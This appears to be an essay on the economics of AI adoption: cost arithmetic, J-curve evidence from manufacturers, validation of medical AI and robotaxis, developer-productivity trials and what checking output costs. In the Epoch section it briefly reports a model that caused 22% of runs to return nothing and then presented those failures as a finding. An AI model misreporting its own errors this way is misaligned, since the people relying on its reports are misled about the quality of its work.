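Simple arithmetic shows why the rest of the work matters so much. Suppose one step accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and becomes *a* times cheaper. If nothing else changes, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is:

(1 − s) + s/a

If one step accounts for half the cost of a process, making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55% of the original. Making it 1,000 times cheaper cuts the total only to about 50%, because the other costs stay the same. Amdahl's law is the equivalent rule for computer running time.

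In 2020, Katharina Schwarze and colleagues published a detailed costing of clinical genome testing at one British centre. Testing a patient with a rare disease used three samples and cost £7,050. The chemicals and other consumables for sequencing made up about 70% of that. If they became ten times cheaper, the test would cost about £2,600. Even if they were free, staff, equipment and everything else would still cost about £2,100, excluding genetic counselling.

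An insurance clerk might spend an hour on each claim, including 20 minutes drafting a letter. An AI system that drafts ten times faster would cut the hour to 42 minutes. If the clerk then spends eight minutes checking the letter, the claim takes 50 minutes. A system that drafted instantly would save only two more minutes, so quicker checking would now help more than quicker drafting.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the time that current uses of AI can save. Bick and colleagues estimate that workers use generative AI for 6.3% of work hours and that it saves them 2.2% of their work time. On those estimates, work that now takes 100 hours would take 102.2 hours without AI, and the part now done with AI would take 8.5 hours instead of 6.3. That part is about 8% of the 102.2 hours, so workers would save about 8% of their time if AI did all of it instantly. Saving more would require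 using AI for more kinds of work.

The formula assumes that people leave the other steps alone, so it misses the largest gains from electrification. Power was a modest part of a factory's costs, but unit drive also cut the cost of buildings and of moving materials. The formula also leaves out new products, such as the prenatal blood test that cheap sequencing made possible, because they have no earlier version whose cost could fall. It is most useful for estimating what a technology will save when people add it to existing work without changing the other steps.

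### American manufacturers

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, 2025) is the largest study of whether AI produces a J-curve. The team worked with the Census Bureau, which asked managers of manufacturing plants in 2021 whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23% of plants did. The survey predates ChatGPT, so these were mostly systems that inspect products or predict demand and breakdowns.

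In a simple comparison, plants that used more AI had higher output. Once the team adjusted for size, industry, other technology, management practices and equipment, the relationship reversed, and a plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Better-run plants are usually the first to adopt new technology, which would bias this estimate upwards, so the true loss might be larger.

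To get closer to cause and effect, McElheran and colleagues used an instrument, a factor that affects whether a plant uses AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. Their instrument was whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The estimated loss was far larger, at 44%, and profit fell by about $11 million, as much as an average plant earned. They do not treat this result as typical, because it applies to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise. These plants were about 3% of the sample and had digitised less of their information than average.

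The instrument, whether a manager named expertise as a barrier, is open to doubt. Only 12% of managers did, and the other 88% probably include many who had never considered AI. Managers of productive plants may also be better at noticing what they lack, which would make AI look harmful when it was not. McElheran and colleagues checked workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single plant, where the answer did not predict AI use. It did not predict productivity there either, which is reassuring, though those plants differ from the rest.

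The other method avoids this problem by comparing each firm with its own past. Among about 55,000 manufacturing firms, those that used more AI by 2017 had lost about 2% in performance since 2012. From 2017 to 2021, these early users grew faster than other firms in jobs, sales and output per worker.

This is the closest the study comes to observing a whole J-curve. But the later figures cover only firms that survived to 2021, and firms often recover after a bad spell, whatever caused it. McElheran and colleagues also do not know the year each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say when the gains overtook the losses. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* included the phrase "causal evidence", but the abstract of the December 2025 version does not.

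The study is strongest on what happened inside the plants. Those that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. These are signs of real disruption, not just of investments that statisticians miss. The productivity losses fell mainly on older plants, many of which had stopped reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping such practices explains about half of the older plants' losses. Older plants already had complementary assets, but these assets suited the old way of working, and AI disrupted them.

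### Listed companies and start-ups

In a study of large American companies, Yu and colleagues found that, after controlling for year, non-technology firms piloting AI had net profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than they would have had without AI. Those that had built AI into their whole business had margins 12.6 points higher.

The second figure is about as large as the average company's entire margin of 12% and comes from only 19 companies, so AI is unlikely to account for all of it. The dip was no longer statistically significant once Yu and colleagues allowed for trends within each sector. Their J-curve runs across levels of adoption, not time, so a company could stay at the pilot stage for years and never reach the rise. Yu and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

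Chatterji and colleagues' data on ChatGPT Enterprise customers fit the theory more loosely. Public companies that bought the product had previously spent more on research and on selling and administration, relative to their size. Chatterji and colleagues read this as a sign that earlier investment in know-how helps. It could equally mean that companies with more office work have more use for a chatbot.

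*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups in a three-month online accelerator (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). A randomly chosen group received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the control group, these firms found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment and did not want more staff.

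Because firms were assigned to groups at random, better founders or richer firms cannot explain the difference. The result is direct evidence for the theory's main claim, that knowing how to reorganise work around a technology has value of its own. Kim and colleagues varied what the founders knew, not whether they could use AI, so the result does not measure the effect of AI itself. The largest revenue gains were among the top tenth of firms, so most start-ups probably gained much less than the average. Start-ups also have few established ways of working to change. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms suffered smaller losses than old ones, so an established insurer or hospital given the same information might need far longer to act on it.

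### Pilot early, commit late

Firms may also delay investing because waiting is the better choice. When an investment is hard to undo and the future is uncertain, the chance to decide later is valuable in itself, much like a financial option to buy shares at a fixed price. Economists call this chance a real option.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies the idea to AI. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI companies, and his numbers are illustrations and not estimates. In his model a firm's earnings from AI are its own skill multiplied by the capability of the available AI. Today its skill is 0.8 and AI's capability is 1. A full system costs 2 to install. The firm has three choices:

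- Deploy now, earning money at once and learning a little, though the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI.
- Run a pilot for 0.12, which raises its skill to 1.2 but earns nothing yet.
- Wait, spend nothing, and decide next period.

Suppose the firm expects AI's capability to reach 1.8, and a system installed now would capture 20% of the improvement. The system would work as if AI had reached 1.16. After some practice the firm's skill would be 1, so it would earn 1.16 next period, worth about 1.10 today. Deploying now is therefore worth 0.8 − 2 + 1.10, or −0.10. If the firm waits, it will install the system only if AI's capability passes 2.5, because below that level a firm with a skill of 0.8 would earn less than 2. A pilot lowers that threshold to about 1.67.

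| Expected AI capability | Improvement captured by an installed system | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and the installed system captures only 20% of the improvement, deploying gains 0.11 and the pilot gains 0.61. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the case against committing to today's version. If a firm can easily swap one model for another, deploying now is the better choice. Harvard Business School similarly warns firms, in an article on the start-up experiment, not to tie themselves to one AI provider before the technology has settled.

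Set-up costs matter as much as progress. If the set-up cost in the first row were 0.5 instead of 2, deploying and piloting would be worth nearly the same, 1.40 and 1.46, and waiting only 0.89. This may help explain why chatbots, which cost almost nothing to start using, spread much faster than systems that require a firm to rebuild its processes.

The model gives the firm only one later date to deploy, by which time it knows how good AI has become. Real firms face the same choice again the next year, with another improvement expected, and could put off deploying for a very long time. Tewari also leaves competition out of the main model, but notes that a firm deploys sooner if delay would lose it customers. A little evidence suggests that firms do wait. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues in which firms whose staff did work more exposed to generative AI cut investment after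 ChatGPT's release. Those firms may also have cut back because they feared that AI would shrink their business.

If firms often wait to adopt AI while it is improving rapidly, low deployment in those years is weak evidence that AI does not work, and a curve fitted to data from those years will underestimate later use. Deployment could speed up when progress slows, because firms would lose less by committing.

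### Can anyone check the theory in advance?

Some technologies that spread quickly needed few new investments. The prenatal blood test fitted into an existing routine, and the video recorder needed only a television and tapes. But mobile phones needed masts across whole countries and still reached about two billion subscriptions by 2005, roughly 25 years after the first commercial network. Phone companies could pay for the masts themselves and recover the money from customers. So the number of complementary assets may matter less than whether one party can afford to supply them and profit from it.

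The theory can also be hard to disprove. Testing patients' genes before prescribing drugs needs little equipment, yet it spread slowly. The theory can account for this if insurance payments and doctors' training are added to the list of complementary assets. They may belong there, but if analysts can extend the list after every delay, no delay can count against the theory. The J-curve has a similar weakness unless its supporters say how long the dip should last.

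David's comparison between the computer and the dynamo is one of the few cases that can be checked against later outcomes. It implied that computers would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade. The prediction was right about the direction but included no date, and growth slowed again after about 2004.

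A fairer test would list what each use of AI requires before anyone knows how far it has spread. Castellacci offers a starting point, arguing that costs rise when an application is new to its market, when a firm builds it in-house, and when its purpose moves from saving money to winning customers or making discoveries. He therefore expects uses to cluster where these costs are low. He illustrates his categories with inventories that include 3,611 applications in the US federal government. Those applications already exist, so a stricter test would predict which kinds will grow next.

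The Census Bureau could provide another test by surveying the same American manufacturing plants again. In 2021, 43% of plant managers cited cost as a barrier to AI and 28% could not identify a use for it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that plants with cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to use AI, while a plant's earlier productivity made no difference. If the theory is right, plants that had those tools but no AI in 2021 should have adopted it sooner than similar plants without them, and falling prices should have had little effect on adoption at plants that had no use for it.

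## Validation: trials of whether output can be relied on

Validation means showing that people can rely on a technology's output in the setting where they will use it. A plant manager who has bought the software and trained the staff still has to find out whether the output is right. Validation is another complementary asset, but extra money speeds it up only a little because some failures take years to appear.

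People can validate output in advance or as it arrives. A hospital laboratory proves that a blood analyser works before using it on patients, and doctors then trust its readings without repeating them. An editor, by contrast, checks every draft. Medical devices mostly need proof in advance, while most office uses of AI so far depend on somebody checking each result.

### The ladder of proof for a medical test

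A medical test needs three kinds of proof, each harder to get than the one before. Analytic validity means the test measures correctly. A PSA test, for example, must report the amount of PSA actually in the blood. Clinical validity means the measurement predicts illness. Clinical utility means patients fare better when their doctors use the test.

The manufacturer also needs a regulator's permission to sell the test and an insurer's agreement to pay for it. The times below are rough, and the steps can overlap.

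| Step | What someone has to show | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic validity | The test measures correctly | Months |
| Clinical validity | The measurement predicts illness | One to several years |
| US regulatory clearance | The test is safe and does what its label says | About five months by the usual route, about a year for a new type of device |
| Payment | The test is worth paying for | Often several years |
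| Clinical utility | Patients do better | Five to twenty years |

Insurers can take longer to cover a technology than regulators take to clear it. Sexton and colleagues (2023) followed 64 new kinds of medical technology that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019, and found that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, took a median of 5.7 years to give even nominal coverage. The FDA mainly asks whether a test detects what its label says, while insurers often want evidence that it helps patients. A small company can therefore get clearance and still earn almost nothing for years while it collects that evidence.

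Most laboratory discoveries stall long before routine use. George Poste, a biomedical researcher, wrote in *Nature* in 2011 that about 150,000 papers had claimed thousands of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), but fewer than 100 were in routine clinical use. Early studies often compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers, and the difference in biomarker levels shrinks when doctors test people with vague symptoms.

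Some tests find disease early but fail at the last step, when a trial checks whether using them reduces deaths. In 1981, researchers described CA-125, a protein that is often high in women with ovarian cancer. A British trial that began in 2001 assigned about 200,000 women to screening or no screening, and one group had yearly CA-125 tests. These tests found more cancers at an early stage. But the trial's final results, reported in 2021, forty years after the protein was described, showed that 0.6% of women had died of the disease in every group. Doctors still use CA-125 to monitor women they are already treating.

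### Diagnosis in simulation and in use

Trials of medical AI can start with simulated patients, which are cheap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and general physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. Park (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reports that there were 304 of these cases and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians with reference materials scored 47%.

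The comparison favors the system because the physicians were generalists working alone, while hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that much of the gain came from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Better models should therefore raise the score further. But OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a hospital trial of this version would test a system that nobody would still choose to install.

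EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In terms of the ladder, the *Science* result is strong evidence that the system can name a disease from accurate answers, but not that it helps patients.

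In older trials, people using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians written cases in 2023 and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial with about 1,300 members of the public. Given the full description of a case, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so in under 35% of cases, no better than people using whatever they normally would. Users left out important details or overlooked the right answer when the chatbot gave it, and neither problem would show up in a test of the model alone. Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may ask better questions.

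### The sepsis alarm

External validation means testing a system on patients from outside the place where its developers built it. The best-known failure is Epic's alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is the largest American supplier of hospital records software, and hundreds of hospitals were using the alarm when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in 2021.

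Epic had reported that its model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At the recommended setting, it caught a third of sepsis cases and gave false alarms for 17% of the other patients. Among 1,000 hospital stays, 70 of them with sepsis, it would give about 23 correct alerts and 158 false ones. Doctors would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

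One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which usually means that the doctor already suspected an infection. Epic later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Hospitals had installed the alarm because it came with software they already owned, and outsiders tested it only afterwards. A forecaster who counted the hospitals using it would have seen rapid adoption of a tool that barely worked.

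### Trials, clearances and claims

Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence for medical AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which began in 2021 with about 106,000 women, AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, where normally two read every scan. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Because some cancers would never have caused harm, the researchers waited to count those that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The new method was therefore at least as safe, but nobody yet knows whether it reduces deaths.

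Few medical AI products have evidence this good. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. A 2025 review of 903 such devices found that only about half reported a study of clinical performance, and about 2% of those studies were randomised. Most devices reached the market because they were similar to an earlier one, a route that rarely requires a new trial.

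Insurance claims show that little use followed. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford searched 11 billion American claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for the billing codes of AI procedures. Only two kinds of product had more than 10,000 claims, one that assesses heart arteries from scans and another that looks for diabetic eye disease. Claims undercount use, because hospitals buy much of this software out of their general budgets and cannot bill for it. Being unable to bill also explains some of the slow uptake, since hospitals then need savings elsewhere to pay for the software.

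The diabetic eye test went through every step. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, started in 2010. A trial of 900 patients in ordinary clinics found that the test caught 87% of serious cases and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. In 2018 the FDA allowed it to give a result without a doctor reading the image, and American insurers had a billing code for it from 2021. A later trial offered young people with diabetes either an immediate AI test or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI test completed it, while 22% of the others had an eye examination within six months. Although the product worked early on, it took eleven years to get from the company's founding to a billing code.

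### Radiologists and Watson

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Hinton was roughly right about narrow tasks. In 2020 Google researchers described a system that missed fewer breast cancers than the radiologists who had originally read the scans, and gave fewer false alarms. But his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, which used hundreds of AI models, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

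Radiologists also do more than read images. One study found that radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Software that read every image instantly and needed no checking would therefore leave 64% of their work. Demand for scans has also grown, so hospitals can need more radiologists even when each one reads faster.

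IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, failed in a different way. Its main evidence was concordance, the share of cases in which it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. A hospital group in India reported 93% agreement on breast cancer, while a Korean hospital reported 49% on colon cancer. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. A system that always agreed with the doctors would be useless, and nobody knew who was right when Watson disagreed. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations and showed that doctors in New York had trained the system largely on invented patients. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, had already spent $62 million on a separate Watson project and dropped it without using it to treat any patients.

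### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars must also be proven reliable before use, since a passenger in the back seat cannot check each turn. Company leaders repeatedly forecast that this would take a few years.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, Google's former project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
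| Ford, 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Almost none were |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019: a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how much road testing it would take to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its driving *n* miles without one would be e^(−rn), where *r* is the rate per mile. That chance falls below 5% once *n* reaches ln(20)/*r*, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25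 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a major change to the software would arguably restart the count.

Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can compare their rates sooner. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company analysed its own record, but it took much of the data from crash reports that it must file with the government. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, lost trust in 2023 when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street and California suspended its permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi service a year later.

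Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber handles more than 250 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide. Seventeen years after Google began the project that became Waymo, the most successful robotaxi service had about 0.2% of Uber's weekly volume.

### Software, where a test takes seconds

Programmers can check much of their work by running it. Automated tests take seconds or minutes, a failure harms nobody, and a programmer can undo a bad change. AI companies can also use such tests to train models, which is one reason AI has improved so fast at programming. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6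 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and for public models the length has reached up to 27 hours of a skilled person's work.

METR also ran the best-known trial of whether AI helps experienced programmers. In early 2025 it recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20%.

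METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR regards the figures as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

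An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. Self-reports are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's trial, which found a slowdown. The survey covered different people from the trial, but the trial had shown how badly programmers judge their own speed. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

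Passing automated tests is also an easier standard than being good enough to use. In a 2026 study, METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written fixes. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments, so the rejected share would probably be smaller now.

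### Work that a client or employer would accept

Outside programming, someone usually has to judge the output by eye. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise came from better software around the models.

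Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning experiments. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. On every task, the work would have needed revision or been returned to its author. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

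A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who chose by that index would have had no reason to prefer either. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so the percentages may not apply to accounting or legal work.

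An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails in the same places each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when a group counted only if all sixteen answers (four tries at each variant) were right.

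If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question and comparing the answers exposes mistakes on the questions it sometimes gets right, but not on those it always gets wrong.

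These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working alone answered 91% of a sample of these questions correctly. They erred most often on arithmetic and logic, whereas 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so an employer used to catching human mistakes would look for the wrong kinds of error.

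### What checking costs

A simple formula shows when AI saves time despite its mistakes. Let *H* be the time a person needs to do a task without AI, *C* the time needed to instruct the AI and check its output, and *f* the share of outputs that fail the check, after which the person does the task from scratch. On average a task with AI takes *C* + *fH*, so using AI pays when:

C + fH < H

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, checking an AI's output takes 45, and failed outputs are redone by hand. If 20% of outputs fail, the average time is 45 + 12 = 57 minutes, and AI saves 3. If better models cut the failure rate to 5%, the average is 48 minutes and the saving rises only to 12. A perfect model would save 15. Cutting the checking time to 15 minutes, with 20% of outputs still failing, would save 33.

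This may help explain METR's slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and at that rate AI saves time only if asking, waiting and checking together take less than 44% of the time it takes to write the code by hand. People who know a project well write code quickly, so that limit is short for them. The estimate is rough because a suggestion is smaller than a task and programmers often repair bad output instead of starting again.

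People save the most time when they can stop checking the output. Let *L* be the time lost to a mistake that nobody catches. Using the output unchecked loses *fL* on average, which is less than *C* + *fH* when *f* is below *C*/(*L* − *H*). The table uses the same task and assumes that each uncaught mistake takes 100 hours of work to put right.

| Failure rate | Minutes saved with checking | Minutes saved without checking |
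|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | −1,140 |
| 5% | 12 | −240 |
| 1% | 14 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 54 |

As the failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, the user saves about two more minutes per task and may well conclude that further progress no longer matters. Somewhere below 1%, it becomes better not to check the output, and the saving soon more than triples. This switch happens at a higher failure rate when mistakes do little harm. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. For a missed cancer, *L* is very large, so the failure rate has to be very low, and proving that it is takes a trial like the Swedish one.

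Firms could also cut *C* by having one AI system check another, which works to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that models from rival companies often fail on the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models got the same one wrong and almost always got the other three right. Hong found that models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

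## Does the comparison hold for AI, and how should it enter a forecast?

Lab-on-a-chip, genomics and the electric motor are a useful guide to AI only if the things that slowed them also slow AI. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that they do in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. Their critics think AI differs from those technologies in ways that should make it spread faster.

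### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better methods relax only some of them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists the limits that remain, including unreliable products and the time that users need to learn and organisations need to change. He expects generative AI to become part of most office work, as the internet did. The internet took a few decades to do so and had only a small effect on productivity.

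The stages also feed back into each other. Developers need to see how a product fails in use before they can improve it, and they can do this quickly only when failures do little harm. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated trials, but this took two decades because each version could be trusted on only slightly harder roads than the last. Firms also keep much of their knowledge private or never write it down, so many of them have to go through the same process separately.

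*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates the original essay's argument. It says that the essay's timeline does not depend on AI progress stalling, and that readers who warmed to the essay after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 release may have misunderstood it. It also distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024.

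Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs in one way. People adopted the internet gradually, as computers and connections became cheaper, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to still set the pace. They put more emphasis than before on removing the obstacles. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials remain slow, they ask whether trials could be sped up, for example by doing some of the testing in simulation. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own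 test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

The argument is more useful for explaining delays than for predicting how long they will last. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core claim "very weak" and almost tautological, since few people would deny that a technology has to be used before it changes anything. A forecaster can check only their estimate that the change will take decades, which rests mainly on the comparison with earlier technologies.

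### The case that AI is different

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects that comparison. It groups AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years, rather than with the personal computer. Surveys of adults also miss companies that build AI into their own software. But the paper concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The main disagreement is over how much AI will eventually change, and the paper argues that slow institutions are evidence about institutions rather than about AI.

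*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, gives two reasons AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. Firms had to restructure jobs to suit those technologies, but AI might adapt itself to the job. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might also out-compete cautious firms and force them to adopt AI too.

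Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work, which suggests that the models cannot yet do this alone. They also think AI mostly speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick. In law, they expect opposing sides to use the time saved to produce more work against each other.

Spending on AI is the best evidence for the critics. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Customers would not pay 15 times as much within two years for something they barely used. But revenue measures what firms spend on AI, and firms can spend heavily on a technology for years before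 their productivity rises, as American factories did with electric motors.

### Testing the claimed differences

One way to test the differences is to ask whether they would have helped the two laboratory technologies that spread more slowly than forecast.

| Claimed difference | Lab-on-a-chip | Genomics |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on devices people already own | Large help, since most chips needed a separate instrument | Little help, since patients only had to give a sample |
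| Improves after purchase | Some help, as new cartridges for GeneXpert showed | Little help, since sequencing became far cheaper and prescribing hardly changed |
| Serves many sectors | Large help, since each market was too small to support suppliers | Little help, since the same machines already served many fields |
| Does the integration work | Some help with software, little with moulding and chemistry | Large help with interpreting results |
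| Lets new firms bypass old ones | Little help, since Claros still needed approval | Some help, since 23andMe sold directly to the public |

Lab-on-a-chip would have gained more from the five differences than genomics would have, because its problems were mostly in making and selling a product. None of them would have made common gene variants better at predicting disease.

AI has clearly spread faster because it runs on devices people already have. At least 700 million people a week now use the leading AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because it took another year to reach 200 million, but that slowdown did not last. Intensity of use has grown more slowly than the number of users.

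Improving a product after purchase helps most where nobody has to prove the product again. An office can use a better chatbot overnight, but a hospital needs to know that the new version is as safe as the one it tested. In December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance that lets makers of AI devices get planned updates authorised in advance. This removes some of the delay, but only for changes the maker can describe beforehand.

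Serving many sectors makes AI more likely to succeed somewhere, because the product can survive a failure in one industry. It has much less effect on when any particular industry adopts AI, since a bank learns little from a hospital's trial.

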